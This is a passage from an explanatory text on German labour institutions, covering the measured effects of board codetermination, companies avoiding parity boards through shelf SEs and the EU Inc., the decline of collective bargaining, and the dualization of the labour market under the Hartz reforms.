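Changes within countries would be better evidence. If a country starts to insure its entrepreneurs better while similar countries do not, Acemoglu and colleagues would expect it to produce fewer high-impact patents, especially in research-intensive industries. Stiglitz would expect no decline, and perhaps an increase. The comparison has to isolate the effect of rewards for innovators, since a reform that only made dismissals harder would not test the model. If the United States adopted better insurance, Acemoglu and colleagues would expect slower growth everywhere, but by their own numbers the difference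 would be less than 0.4 percentage points a year and hard to detect.

Stiglitz proposes measuring whether important innovations flow disproportionately from the United States to Scandinavia, after adjusting for country size. Patent citations would capture only part of this flow, because ideas such as just-in-time production spread without patents.

A break in the exchange of technology would test dependence most directly. In Acemoglu and colleagues' basic model, the leader learns nothing from its followers, so it would lose nothing, while followers would have to reduce insurance or accept lower incomes. If countries instead specialize in different kinds of innovation, as Hall and Soskice argue, the United States would suffer too, losing access to improvements in fields such as machine tools. Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest that trade could sustain different institutions through specialization,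 in which case protective economies and the United States would depend on each other.

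## What codetermination costs, and how firms avoid it

Codetermination may have survived foreign competition because it costs firms little. In the race-to-the-bottom game, a country abandons a strict rule only if it gains by doing so. If employees' seats on the supervisory board hardly affect wages, investment or profits, Germany would gain almost nothing by abolishing them, and their survival would be weak evidence that a more expensive institution could last. Economists have measured these effects using reforms in several countries and mostly found them small. Yet a growing number of large German companies operate without the boards that the law prescribes, which is hard to explain if the boards cost them so little.

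### Why investment was supposed to fall

In a 1979 passage that Jäger and Schoefer quote, Jensen and Meckling also expected codetermination to shrink the whole country's capital stock, raise unemployment and reduce workers' income.

Economists call the mechanism hold-up. Suppose a company can buy a machine for 100 that will earn 120 after other costs. Once the machine is in place, the owners cannot get their money back, so workers with power over the company can demand part of the return. If the workers take 30, the owners get 90 and lose 10. Owners who foresee this do not buy the machine, although it would have earned 20 more than it cost.

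Codetermination could do serious damage through hold-up without changing wages. Employees with more power get a larger share of what the company earns, but the company earns less if it invests less. Researchers testing for hold-up therefore have to measure investment as well as wages.

### The reform of August 1994

German law assigns employee board seats mainly by company size, and large companies differ from small ones in many other ways, so simply comparing companies with and without employee representatives doesn't isolate the representatives' effect. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, avoided this problem by comparing stock corporations formed before and after 10 August 1994, when a reform exempted new ones from the one-third rule. A corporation formed in July 1994 normally had employee representatives on its board permanently, while one formed in September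 had none unless it grew past 500 employees.

Jäger and colleagues compared corporations founded within two years of the cut-off, using social security records and adjusting for differences between their workers. Older companies might still pay more simply because they are older. As a check, the economists also looked at limited liability companies, whose rules did not change in 1994. With *W* for the average logarithm of wages, the effect of the board seats is

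(*W* older corporations − *W* newer corporations) − (*W* older LLCs − *W* newer LLCs)

For example, if the older stock corporations paid 3 percent more than the newer ones, and the older limited liability companies paid 2 percent more than theirs, the board seats would account for only about 1 percentage point of the 3 percent difference.

The main estimates of the wage effect of having employees on the board lay between 0.4 and 2.3 percent, and the data ruled out effects above about 4 percent. By comparison, estimates of how much more American workers earn with a union are typically 10 to 20 percent. Workers also did not seem to get a larger share of their company's success when employees sat on the board. A company with 10 percent more output per worker paid about 0.7 percent higher wages, with or without them.

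Investment did not fall either. The companies with employee representatives had, if anything, more capital per worker, and their value added per worker was 2 to 8 percent higher. Jäger and colleagues found no clear difference in profits, though they had no data on dividends. They also found no sign that founders had manipulated registration dates or that one group of companies had closed more often.

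These results are strong evidence against hold-up in the companies they cover. But fewer than 10 percent of those companies had more than 500 employees, and employees held only a third of the board seats. The reform therefore does not test parity boards, on which employees hold half the seats in companies with more than 2,000 employees.

The comparison would also miss any harm that affected all German companies. If codetermination had made investors wary of Germany, corporations formed in July and September 1994 would both have found it harder to raise money, and the comparison would show no difference between them. Testing Jensen and Meckling's claim about the national capital stock therefore requires other evidence.

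### Evidence on parity boards

Research on parity boards is older and less conclusive. In 1981 Jan Svejnar estimated that the coal and steel law of 1951, which gives shareholders no casting vote, had raised wages in these industries by 6 percent compared with industries it did not cover. He used average pay for whole industries, so his estimate could include the effect of anything else that raised wages in coal and steel at the time. In 1993 Felix FitzRoy and Kornelius Kraft found that the 1976 Act had only small effects on labour costs per employee.

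Other economists have compared companies just above and just below 2,000 employees. Those below the threshold already reserve a third of their board seats for employees, so the comparison measures only the effect of moving from a third to a half. Companies near the threshold may also cross it from one year to the next as their workforce changes.

Employees may have more influence than the formal voting rules suggest, so this step could matter even though the casting vote lets shareholders win a tie. Supervisory boards reach most decisions unanimously, according to interviews cited by Jäger and colleagues, and employee members may win concessions before a vote. The boards also often approve large investments and help decide whether the company joins an employer association, so even a minority of employee members can take part in decisions that indirectly affect wages.

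### Finland, France and comparisons between countries

Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer measured the effect of Finland's 1991 reform by comparing firms that had 150 to 250 employees before it with firms that had 50 to 149, too few for the new right to apply. Wages rose slightly in the covered firms, and labour productivity rose more. Investment and survival also tended to improve, and the economists found no harmful effects.

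The reform coincided with the start of Finland's depression. The comparison is valid only if the depression would have affected both groups in the same way without the reform, and smaller firms may have been more vulnerable. Finnish representation is also usually weaker than Germany's, so even if the estimates are right, they are better evidence about the effects of regular access to information than about the effects of power over decisions.

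France is a harder test because its unions and managers are much more hostile to each other. A reform that Jäger and Schoefer date to 2015 required some large French firms to admit employee representatives to their boards. Jäger and Schoefer report that a study of the reform by Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke (2025) found results similar to those from Germany and Finland. This weakens the objection that codetermination is harmless only where unions and managers already cooperate.

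Jäger, Schoefer and Shakked Noy looked for economy-wide effects of 10 major codetermination reforms, using data from 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019. They compared each reforming country with a "synthetic control", a combination of countries without a reform that resembled the reforming country beforehand. If the two later diverged, the reform was a possible cause. They found no significant effect on wage growth, labour's share of income, productivity growth or growth in GDP per person.

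This result is reassuring but imprecise. The yearly estimates for wage growth ranged from roughly −2 to +2 percentage points, with wide confidence intervals. If codetermination reduced wage growth by half a percentage point a year, wages would be about 5 percent lower after ten years, and this comparison could easily miss that. The economy-wide effects that worried Jensen and Meckling are the least certain, and the best-measured effects come from small German companies.

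### Why the effects are small

Jäger and Schoefer offer three explanations. The laws give employees little formal authority, since shareholders can almost always outvote them. Surveys suggest that many European firms already involve employees informally, so a seat on the board adds little. Finally, industry-wide bargaining, strong labour law and fairly cooperative relations at work may already solve the problems that board representation could address.

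If codetermination has small effects because employees have little authority, it has survived competition partly because shareholders tolerate a rule that takes little from them. A version that gave employees real control might provoke much stronger resistance. If the effects are small because other institutions already serve the same purpose, they could be larger, for better or worse, in a country that lacks those institutions. Jäger and Schoefer are therefore cautious about applying the European results to the United States.

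Works councils may cost employers more than board seats do, because some of their rights let them hold up a decision until a conciliation committee rules. The 1994 reform did not change these rights, so studies of it cannot isolate their effect. *Mitbestimmung wirkt* (Budde, Dohmen and colleagues, 2025) found lower staff turnover and stable wages where councils had more blue-collar members. This result concerns who sits on the council and does not measure the cost of having one.

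German employers complain above all about delay. In September 2026 the employers' confederation BDA proposed letting employers act provisionally in urgent cases without the council's consent, according to dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026). It also wants deadlines for talks about closures and mass redundancies, after which the employer could decide alone. A company can lose an order because it cannot reorganize its shifts in time, but the BDA's complaint does not establish how often this happens. Delay can also give employees time to propose a cheaper alternative.

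### The decline of parity boards

The BDA, an employers' association, opposed the 1976 Act as a restriction on business, and the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) opposed it because of the casting vote, according to taz's *50 Jahre Mitbestimmungsgesetz*. The Bundestag still passed it on 18 March 1976 with about 95 percent of the votes, and it took effect on 1 July.

Fifty years later, Federal Constitutional Court president Stephan Harbarth praised codetermination as a source of political stability. Preuß also reports in *Gewerkschaften sehen „schleichende Demontage“ des Mitbestimmungsrechts* that DGB head Yasmin Fahimi warned that employees in large companies have a say less and less often.

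The figures support her. The I.M.U., a research institute of the union-affiliated Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, counts companies that have more than 2,000 employees in Germany and no exemption from the Act. Just under 57 percent of them had a parity board in 2025, down from about 67 percent in 2019. About 500, with at least 3.18 million employees, had none.

For an earlier count, Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2024) started from its own records of companies with parity boards and then searched for other companies of the same size. The institute wants stricter laws, so it has an interest in finding avoidance. But such a search is most likely to miss companies without parity boards, and if it missed some, the true share with parity boards would be even lower.

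In Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Mitbestimmungsvermeidung und -ignorierung nimmt rapide zu*, the legal scholar Sebastian Sick distinguishes companies that use a legal construction to escape the Act from those that fall under it but unlawfully ignore it. Figures from Böckler Impuls (2024), the foundation's newsletter, show that both groups grew:

| Share of large companies without an exemption | 2019 | 2022 |
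|---|---|---|
| Parity board | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| No parity board, by legal means | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| No parity board, in breach of the law | 12.0% | 15.9% |

The totals suggest that much of the recent decline in the percentage of large companies with parity boards comes from companies that grow large without ever having one. In 2022, 656 of 1,084 companies had a parity board. If the roughly 500 companies without one made up 43 percent of the total in 2025, there were about 1,160 companies, and some 660 of them had parity boards. The number of parity boards had therefore hardly changed in three years, while the number of large companies without one had grown. Some companies may have dropped their boards while others set them up, which the totals would not show.

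### The European Company without employees

Many companies avoid parity boards by becoming a European Company, or SE (*Societas Europaea*), a corporate form under EU law to which the German codetermination acts do not directly apply. When companies found an SE, management negotiates employees' rights with a special body that represents the workforce. The European rules largely preserve the representation that existed at that time. If a stock corporation has 1,900 employees and employee representatives hold a third of its board seats, it can become an SE and normally keep that arrangement after it passes 2,000 employees.

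A shelf SE goes further. Its founders register a company with no business or employees, so there is nobody to negotiate for a workforce. A buyer later activates it, for example as the holding company of a large group. Mondaq, a legal commentary website, describes this use as well established in Germany.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether the buyer then had to hold the missing negotiations. In the *Olympus* case, the European Court of Justice ruled on 16 May 2024 that it generally does not, even if the SE acquires majority stakes in subsidiaries that employ people. Negotiations may be necessary only in exceptional cases of abuse. Germany's Federal Labour Court, which had referred the case and leaned towards the opposite view, followed the ruling in November 2024.

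A group whose subsidiaries employ 5,000 people can therefore make a shelf SE its parent company and usually have no employee representatives on the SE's board. According to taz, the housing company Vonovia, the online retailer Zalando and the vaccine maker BioNTech have avoided parity boards by using an SE. The discount supermarkets Aldi and Lidl use foundations instead.

The German government announced on 2 July 2026 that it would stop companies from using shelf SEs to get around codetermination, but it has not yet published a draft law. The law could require negotiations once an activated SE has enough employees, or define abuse more precisely. But because the SE's rules come mainly from EU law, a thorough reform may require the EU to change its directive on employee involvement. Companies could also avoid codetermination by switching to another legal form, such as a limited partnership,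 which the 1976 Act does not normally cover.

### EU Inc.

On 18 March 2026, the European Commission proposed another corporate form, the EU Inc., which would exist alongside national forms and give founders one set of company rules throughout the EU. Under Article 12 of the proposal, a newly founded EU Inc. would follow the codetermination rules of the country where it has its registered seat. Founders could choose that country freely and put their headquarters in a different one.

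Legal 500's *Die EU Inc. als neue Herausforderung für die Unternehmensmitbestimmung* (2026) points out that companies using the EU Inc. form could choose the member state whose rules suit employers best. A company that operated mainly in Germany could register in a country that requires no employee representatives on boards. Even if it registered in Germany, German codetermination law might not apply, because the German acts list the corporate forms they cover and the EU Inc. is not among them.

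The Commission says companies must not use the new form, the EU Inc., to evade employees' rights. Existing EU safeguards would apply when a company converts, merges or divides across borders, so a German company with a parity board could not drop the board simply by becoming an EU Inc. New companies would have more freedom, and they already seem to account for much of the decline in coverage.

The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung calls the proposal a massive threat to codetermination in *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher* (2026), which is mainly about codetermined companies' lead in digital technology. The German government intends to press for changes. As it stands, the proposal would let founders choose among national codetermination laws, which might create the regulatory competition that trade in goods did not.

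### Whether avoidance means high costs

Firms do not bunch just below the size thresholds, which Jäger and Schoefer cite as another reason to think that codetermination costs them little. If parity boards were very expensive, many companies would stop hiring at 1,990 employees. Corporations also did not delay their registration until after the 1994 reform to escape the one-third rule, although only founders who expected the reform could have done so.

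The absence of bunching, however, only rules out large costs. Suppose that each year a parity board costs a company's owners 200,000 euros, while staying below 2,000 employees would cost them a million in lost profit. They will let the company grow. But if they can avoid the board by changing the company's legal form for a one-time cost of 300,000 euros, they will do that too, because the change pays for itself in less than two years. An economist who looks only at company sizes would miss this avoidance.

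Ignoring the law can be even cheaper than avoiding it legally. Sick found in *Mitbestimmungsfeindlicheres Klima* that only about half of the limited liability companies with 500 to 2,000 employees obeyed the one-third rule. A company that expects to ignore the rule has no reason to stay below 500 employees, which weakens the evidence from bunching, at least at that threshold. Noncompliance is also weak evidence of high costs, because a company that faces no effective penalty may break the rule even if it only mildly dislikes it.

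Some companies choose the SE for other reasons. For instance, it lets them have a single board instead of two and present themselves as European. Owners may also object to sharing control even if profits do not suffer. Families owned about two thirds of the large companies that had legally avoided parity boards in 2022. This figure does not show that family firms avoid the boards more often, because that would require knowing what share of all large companies families own. But a family that wants to keep decisions to itself has a motive to avoid the boards that studies of wages or investment would not detect.

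The two sets of evidence also concern different rules. Jäger and colleagues studied mostly small companies where employees get a third of the board seats, whereas the I.M.U. counts companies that should give employees half. Giving employees a third of the seats could cost owners almost nothing, while giving them half could cost enough to justify paying a lawyer to avoid it. Together, the studies and the figures on avoidance suggest that parity boards impose a modest cost on owners, too small to stop a company from growing but large enough that many avoid it when the law makes that easy.

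Foreign competition does not explain the pattern of avoidance well. According to taz, fewer than a third of retail groups with more than 2,000 employees have a parity board. The share is 12 percent among temporary employment agencies and 7 percent in facility management, which includes cleaning companies. Most of these businesses compete for customers inside Germany, so any competitive pressure to avoid parity boards came mainly from other companies operating there and could have existed without globalization.

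## Liberalization inside institutions that formally survive

Germany's 1976 Codetermination Act has barely changed in fifty years, yet a shrinking share of large companies has the parity boards it requires. Unions and employer associations also still negotiate industry-wide wage agreements, but these cover fewer people and give employers more room to depart from them. An institution can thus keep its form (its rules and organizations) while its function (what it does for the people it covers) shrinks.

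Suppose an industry agreement guarantees 80 of 100 workers a wage of 20 euros an hour. Twenty years later it covers 50 of them, and 25 of those work for firms allowed to pay 18 euros. A list of labour laws would show no change. The coverage rate would show a fall from 80 to 50 percent, but the number of workers guaranteed 20 euros has fallen from 80 to 25.

### Five kinds of gradual change

Streeck and Thelen (2005), in *Beyond Continuity*, describe five ways in which institutions change gradually, without a crisis or one large reform. German labour relations offer an example of each:

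| Kind of change | What happens | German example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | A minor institution spreads at the expense of the dominant one | Individual contracts set pay in more firms, and industry agreements in fewer |
| Layering | Lawmakers or members add a new element to an old institution, and the addition becomes more important | Parliament added a statutory minimum wage to collective bargaining |
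| Drift | A rule stays the same while the world changes around it | Employees of new companies do not elect works councils, so the law on councils reaches fewer people |
| Conversion | People use an institution for a new purpose | Works councils that once enforced industry agreements now negotiate exceptions to them |
| Exhaustion | Normal use of an institution undermines it | Firms shed older workers through early retirement, which raised social contributions and made the remaining workers more expensive |

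Streeck and Thelen criticize researchers who believe in stable national models for understating how much has changed, or for treating every change as a small adjustment that keeps the old system going. But they do not think rich economies are converging on a single model either.

Gradual change does not always hurt workers. Germany introduced a general minimum wage of 8.50 euros an hour in 2015, partly because collective agreements no longer covered many low-paid employees. Workers outside the agreements gained a wage guaranteed by the government rather than by a union, and by 2026 it had risen to 13.90 euros. Bellmann, Dustmann and Fitzenberger (2026), in *Collective Bargaining in Germany*, expect the minimum wage to make bargaining less relevant for low-paid jobs.

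Small changes also do not always add up to a large one. The political scientist Giovanni Capoccia argues that institutions can let the people who run them channel, delay or prevent change from below. German courts arguably did this when they refused to accept that lower pay in return for a job guarantee favoured the worker.

### Union membership

Union density, the share of employees who belong to a union, once seemed to separate coordinated market economies from liberal ones. In Hall and Soskice's data for 1950 to 1992, average density rose from 49 to 57 percent in the coordinated economies and fell from 39 to 34 percent in the liberal ones.

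Germany never followed the average for its type. According to Bellmann and colleagues, union density in the main German confederation fell from 41 percent in 1950 to 29 percent in 1990 and 13 percent in 2024, even though the count includes retired members. By 2019 the coordinated economies had diverged so far that Germany's overall union density was much closer to that of the United States than to Sweden's. In OECD data for that year, about two thirds of employees belonged to a union in Sweden and Denmark, about one in six in Germany and Japan, and one in ten in the United States.

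Low union membership can reduce bargaining coverage in Germany indirectly, since employers join associations partly because they face strong unions. Hall and Thelen point to a close correlation across German industries between union strength and employers' membership in associations. An employer with few union members on its staff has less to fear from leaving its association.

### Who still has an agreement or a works council

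Most of the German figures come from an annual survey of establishments by the IAB, the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Employees under a collective agreement | 68% (2000) | 49% (2023) |
| Establishments under a collective agreement | 44% (2000) | 24% (2023) |
| Employees with a works council, in private establishments with at least five staff | 50% (1996) | 37% (2024) |

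The decline in bargaining coverage may have paused. The employers' confederation BDA (2026), citing the IAB, puts coverage in 2025 at about 50 percent. The Federal Statistical Office put it at 49 percent, the same as in previous years, according to INSM's *Tarifbindung 2025 unverändert bei 49 Prozent*. Böckler Impuls' *Hartnäckige weiße Flecken* (2025) reports that 42 percent of employees had neither a collective agreement nor a works council in 2024, but that this share had stopped growing.

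In 2023 another 26 percent of employees worked for firms that used an agreement as a guide, so only a quarter had a job where no agreement played a role. Bellmann and colleagues conclude that the formal figures overstate the erosion. However, a firm that uses an agreement only as a guide can skip the next pay rise or exclude new staff. These firms pay more than comparable firms that ignore the agreements but less than firms that have signed them. They also depend on other employers continuing to sign agreements they can follow.

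This complicates comparisons between countries. The Arbeitskammer des Saarlandes (2026), a chamber that represents employees, ranks Germany 15th of 26 EU countries for bargaining coverage. The employer-funded institute IW (2026) replies that some countries count firms as covered that Germany would count as uncovered, which alone raises their rates.

Collective bargaining coverage in western Germany has fallen closer to the level in the east, where it was always lower. *The State of Collective Bargaining and Worker Representation in Germany*, which studied the private sector from 2000 to 2008, suggested that western coverage would keep falling until the two roughly matched. By 2023, collective agreements covered 51 percent of employees in the west and 44 percent in the east. The gap in works council coverage also narrowed, from 9 percentage points in 2016 to 4 in 2020, according to the IAB,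 but this was because coverage rose in the east as well as falling in the west.

Low-paid workers are the least likely to have a collective agreement or a works council. Collective agreements covered 34 percent of full-time workers in the lowest-paid tenth in 2021, down from 41 percent in 2010. For workers slightly above the middle of the pay scale, coverage fell from 72 to 62 percent over the same period. The gap between low-paid and better-paid workers is even larger for works councils, which in 2010 represented 13 percent of the lowest-paid tenth and 78 percent of the highest-paid tenth.

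Foreign competition explains only part of the decline. Daniel Baumgarten and Sybille Lehwald, cited by Bellmann and colleagues, found that growing exposure to imports accounted for about a fifth of the fall in manufacturing coverage between 1996 and 2008. In *The Structure of Collective Bargaining and Worker Representation*, Addison, Teixeira and Pahnke found that changes in employers' behaviour mattered far more than changes in the mix of firms, such as the growth of industries with low coverage.

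### Opening clauses and the Pforzheim agreement

Some employers resign from their association, and others switch to a membership that doesn't bind them to the wage agreement, which Böckler Impuls (2026) describes as legally questionable. *Decentralisation of Collective Bargaining in Germany* calls uncontrolled exit "wild" decentralization and considers it a fundamental threat to the bargaining system. In "organised" decentralization, unions and employer associations let individual firms depart from the agreement or settle certain matters with their works councils.

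German firms deviate from the terms of industry agreements mainly through opening clauses, which permit this if the workers' representatives agree. Early clauses concerned working hours and were meant for firms close to bankruptcy. Clauses on pay became important only after 1995. *From Sick Man of Europe to Economic Superstar* (Dustmann, Fitzenberger and colleagues, 2014) reports that fewer than 5 percent of industry agreements in manufacturing had one in 1995, compared with about 60 percent in 2004. In a 2005 survey of works councils, about three quarters of firms with collective agreements used opening clauses of some kind.

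The best-known clause dates from February 2004, when IG Metall and the metal employers reached an agreement at Pforzheim, in Baden-Württemberg. A company no longer had to be in trouble to ask for an exception. It could also ask for one to improve its competitiveness or capacity to invest, if this would save or create jobs. The union and the employer association had to approve each case, so IG Metall could demand something in return, such as a promise not to dismiss anyone for several years.

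A few months later, Siemens threatened to move mobile phone production from two German plants to Hungary. The workforce agreed to work 40 hours a week instead of 35 for the same basic pay, which cut hourly pay by an eighth, and Siemens guaranteed the jobs for two years. In 2005 Siemens sold the business to the Taiwanese company BenQ, whose German subsidiary became insolvent in 2006.

Opening clauses gave works councils more influence while workers' terms got worse. Only a firm with a works council can use such a clause, so employers who want lower costs need the council's cooperation. A researcher who measures the institution's strength by how much works councils negotiate would conclude that it had grown, while one who looks at the resulting hourly pay might conclude the opposite.

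### Flexibility and the German recovery

In the late 1990s, commentators called Germany the sick man of Europe. Unemployment reached 11.1 percent in 2005 but fell to 7.7 percent by 2010, despite a severe world recession. Dustmann and colleagues attribute the recovery mainly to the decentralization of wage bargaining, which kept German labour costs down relative to productivity.

"From Sick Man of Europe to Economic Superstar" traces the change in bargaining to two events around 1990. Reunification cost western Germany about 900 billion euros in net transfers between 1991 and 2003, roughly half a year's GDP. The opening of Eastern Europe also gave German firms low-wage neighbours with suitable skills and stable governments. German companies' investments in Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia were worth only about 1 percent of German GDP in 2000 and 2.3 percent in 2010. But unions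 and works councils believed that more firms could leave, and that threat was enough to win concessions from them, as in the race-to-the-bottom argument.

Between 1995 and 2007, average real wages rose by about 8 percent in German export manufacturing but fell in the rest of the economy. Real pay for workers near the bottom of the wage scale fell sharply. Export manufacturers benefited from the lower wages in other sectors, because other German firms supplied goods and services worth about half the value of their output. They also imported more parts.

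The argument depends heavily on timing. Germany's competitiveness began to improve in 1995, before the euro in 1999 and the Hartz labour market reforms of 2003, so neither can have started the improvement, though both may have contributed later. The Hartz reforms also did not change how unions and employers set wages. Strong foreign demand for German cars and machinery could also have raised exports without any change in bargaining. Dustmann and colleagues estimate that wages would have been higher in 2008, especially for the low-paid, if coverage had stayed at its 1995 level, but they stress that the calculation does not show cause and effect.

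Their comparison with France and Italy suggests why the German system loosened. French and Italian agreements often apply to every firm in an industry, whether or not the firm recognizes them, and coverage remained at about 90 percent in France and 80 percent in Italy. Reformers there would have needed national political agreement to loosen the terms. German employers and unions could loosen theirs by contract, or an employer could leave the system. The form of German bargaining may have survived partly because it allowed so much change in what the agreements did.

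### One direction or three paths

Political economists disagree about whether such changes amount to convergence. In *Trajectories of Neoliberal Transformation* (2017), Lucio Baccaro and Chris Howell compared industrial relations in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Sweden since the 1970s. They found that employer discretion, meaning how freely a firm can set pay, organize work, and hire and dismiss people, grew in all five countries. British governments restricted unions by law, while German firms left employers' associations or negotiated exceptions to collective agreements. Swedish collective agreements still cover nearly all workers, but many leave more decisions about individual pay to local negotiations.

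In *Varieties of Liberalization and the New Politics of Social Solidarity* (2014), Kathleen Thelen distinguishes whether employers still coordinate from how widely a country shares economic risks and rewards, and finds three paths of liberalization. In the United States, markets displaced collective arrangements, and inequality rose steeply. In Germany, manufacturing kept its institutions, but these did not spread to the growing service sector, so protection became more unequal. In Denmark, employers gained flexibility, but the state supported workers with retraining and benefits, and incomes remained much more equal.

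Both accounts can be right because they measure different things. Suppose two countries make dismissal equally easy, but a worker who loses her job loses half her income in one country and keeps 80 percent of it while she retrains in the other. Baccaro and Howell would record the same increase in employer discretion in both, while Thelen would put them on different paths. If employer discretion grows equally everywhere, the original gap between Sweden and Britain also remains.

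Their real disagreement is about how long the differences in equality can last. Generous benefits need political defenders, and unions have usually been among the strongest. If growing employer discretion weakens unions, Danish workers could eventually lose the benefits that made flexibility acceptable. But Thelen attributes those benefits to broad coalitions and an active state, which could survive the loss of some older union powers. Data on benefits and inequality in Denmark over several decades would help settle this, but another measure of employers' freedom to dismiss people would not.

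### Growth models and the strain on exports

Hall and Soskice explain national differences by how firms produce. In *Rethinking Comparative Political Economy* (2016), Baccaro and Jonas Pontusson start instead from who buys the output. Comparing four countries before the 2008 financial crisis, they found that German growth relied on exports and British growth on household spending, much of it financed by borrowing. Exports and household spending both grew in Sweden, while neither did in Italy.

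A component of demand contributes to growth roughly in proportion to its share of GDP. Suppose that a 1 percent cut in wages lowers household spending by 0.6 percent and raises exports by 1 percent because they become cheaper. If household spending is 55 percent of GDP and exports are 40 percent, total demand changes, leaving imports aside, by

−0.6 × 0.55 + 1.0 × 0.40 = +0.07 percent

If exports are only 20 percent of GDP, demand falls by 0.13 percent. Wage restraint can therefore help a country that exports a lot and harm one that doesn't. It also helps less if foreign customers care more about quality than price, because exports then rise less. Baccaro and Pontusson argue that German exports were more sensitive to price than Swedish ones, which gave German exporters a stronger interest in low wages.

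This challenges the theory of comparative institutional advantage. If German exports succeeded partly because services and supplies at home were cheap, their success is weaker evidence that works councils and secure jobs produced better goods. *Wages, Collective Bargaining and Economic Development in Germany* adds that wage moderation held back private demand, leaving a booming export industry beside a largely stagnant domestic economy. Germany's current account surplus, which is mostly the excess of exports over imports, grew from 2001 onward and reached about 8 percent of GDP in 2015, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Germany’s economic upturn since 2000*. Countries could not all follow this strategy at once, because a surplus in one requires deficits in others.

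It also leaves Germany exposed when foreign demand weakens. In 2025 the United States set a tariff of 15 percent on most European goods, and Chinese manufacturers now make many of the cars and machines that China used to buy from Germany. Wage cuts alone are a poor way to offset the tariff. If wages make up a fifth of a product's price, a firm would have to cut them by about 65 percent.

Employers and unions have responded with further concessions. In December 2024 Volkswagen backed away from immediate plant closures, while IG Metall accepted lower pay and more than 35,000 job cuts by 2030, without compulsory redundancies. Bellmann and colleagues think industry bargaining is good at coordinating such adjustments but less able to protect jobs when a whole industry declines. A 2025 agreement for the metal industry in Baden-Württemberg lets a firm short of orders lend workers to one that needs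 them. The workers have up to six months to return to their old jobs. The scheme is open only to union members in firms covered by the agreement, and it is not yet clear how many firms will use it.

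## Protection for core workers only

The 2025 agreement that lets metal firms lend workers to each other does not help a cleaner who works in one of their factories for an outside contractor. Dualization is the widening of such differences in rights and conditions between protected core workers (insiders) and everyone else (outsiders).

General deregulation weakens the rights of all workers. Suppose permanent employees get six months' notice of dismissal and temporary employees get one. If parliament cuts these periods to three months and two weeks, both groups lose protection and the gap between them shrinks. If it abolishes notice only for temporary staff, the gap widens. Firms can also deepen the division without a change in the law by replacing permanent staff with temporary workers.

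Rising wage inequality is also different from dualization. If engineers' salaries double while everyone keeps the same kind of contract, inequality rises without dualization. An agency worker may earn as much per hour as a permanent colleague but have far less security.

### Who shifts the burden onto outsiders

*Insider–Outsider Politics in Industrialized Democracies* (Rueda 2005) argues that social democratic parties often side with insiders, the workers who have secure jobs. Insiders benefit from strict dismissal rules. They gain less from training for the unemployed, which raises their taxes and may prepare others to do their jobs for lower pay. Outsiders want more spending on training and benefits, and they may find work more easily if firms can dismiss people. But outsiders are less active in politics, so left-wing parties have more to lose by disappointing insiders.

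Rueda tested this with data on 16 rich countries between 1973 and 1995. A change from a right-wing to a left-wing government was associated with an immediate increase in severance pay of 0.148 months' wages for a manual worker with ten years' service. Because severance pay in one year strongly predicts the next year's, the estimated long-run increase is much larger:

0.148 ÷ (1 − 0.964) ≈ 4.1 months

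The 0.964 measures how much of a change carries over from year to year. If it were 0.93, the long-run increase would be only about 2.1 months, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule that out. As Rueda had predicted, left-wing governments did not clearly spend more on training, job programmes or unemployment benefits. But when he measured governments' politics by their parties' manifestos, the link between left-wing government and severance pay disappeared.

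Palier and Thelen (2010), in *Institutionalizing Dualism*, object that dualization has gone further in Germany and France than in the Nordic countries, where social democrats are stronger. They trace dualization to deals between large manufacturers and their own workforces. When markets weakened in the 1970s and 1980s, managers wanted to cut costs and employee representatives wanted to save jobs. Both could get much of what they wanted if the firm retired older workers early, used the rest more flexibly and bought services such as cleaning or transport from outside suppliers, whose workers had no part in the deal.

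The German dispute over a minimum wage supports this account. The union for food and restaurant workers, many of whom had low pay and little bargaining power, campaigned for a statutory minimum for more than a decade. According to Palier and Thelen, the manufacturing unions and the main employer confederations both still opposed it as late as 2010. The manufacturing unions feared a statutory minimum would weaken their bargaining autonomy and push down wages in their own industries.

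Political scientists still disagree about the parties' role. *Insider Outsider Representation and Social Democratic Labor Market Policy* (Buergisser and Kurer 2019) contrasts Rueda's view with Herbert Kitschelt's expectation that social democrats would court white-collar voters as manufacturing shrank.

### How Germany divided its labour market

German governments left dismissal protection for permanent staff in large firms mostly alone but loosened the rules around it. The changes that Palier and Thelen describe include:

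| Rule | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Longest permitted agency assignment | 3 months (1972) | No limit (2003) |
| Monthly earnings limit for a mini-job | About 320 euros (1998) | 400 euros (2002 law) |
| Longest period of unemployment insurance for older workers | 32 months | 18 months (Hartz IV) |
| Support after unemployment insurance ends | Related to former earnings | Flat-rate and means-tested (Hartz IV) |

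In 1985 and 1996, Parliament also made fixed-term contracts easier to use. Employers could then offer them for up to two years without giving a special reason.

Manufacturers could let agency workers go in a downturn without dismissing permanent staff. In the 2000s, agency workers made up almost 10 percent of the workforce at the Mercedes-Benz factory in Wörth and 29 percent at another car plant. Works councils negotiated the use of agency workers. In 2017, parliament restored a limit on the length of agency assignments, normally 18 months.

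A mini-job is a part-time job with low earnings and little social insurance. Such jobs originally suited students, pensioners and married women who had insurance from another source. But employers found them cheap, and the number of people whose main job was a mini-job rose from about 2 million in 1991 to 4.7 million in 2005. Another 1.7 million people had one as a second job. Mini-jobbers get no unemployment insurance and build up very little pension.

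Manufacturing unions disliked mini-jobs because they feared their members would have to pay for mini-jobbers' benefits. In 1999 the government made employers contribute 22 percent of mini-jobbers' earnings to the social insurance funds, and the unions largely stopped objecting. The money helped avoid higher contributions on regular jobs, but mini-jobbers got little in return.

Not everyone in non-standard work had lost a better job. Palier and Thelen note that such work made it easier for women to enter the labour market, and that women's participation rose by 8 percentage points between 1995 and 2007. But unlike some fixed-term contracts, mini-jobs did not lead to permanent employment.

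The Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 took their name from Peter Hartz, the Volkswagen personnel director who chaired the commission that proposed them. They removed the limit on agency assignments and expanded mini-jobs. Most workers could now draw unemployment insurance for only 12 months. After that, under the fourth law, Hartz IV, they received a flat-rate benefit, 347 euros a month in 2007, if their household had too little income.

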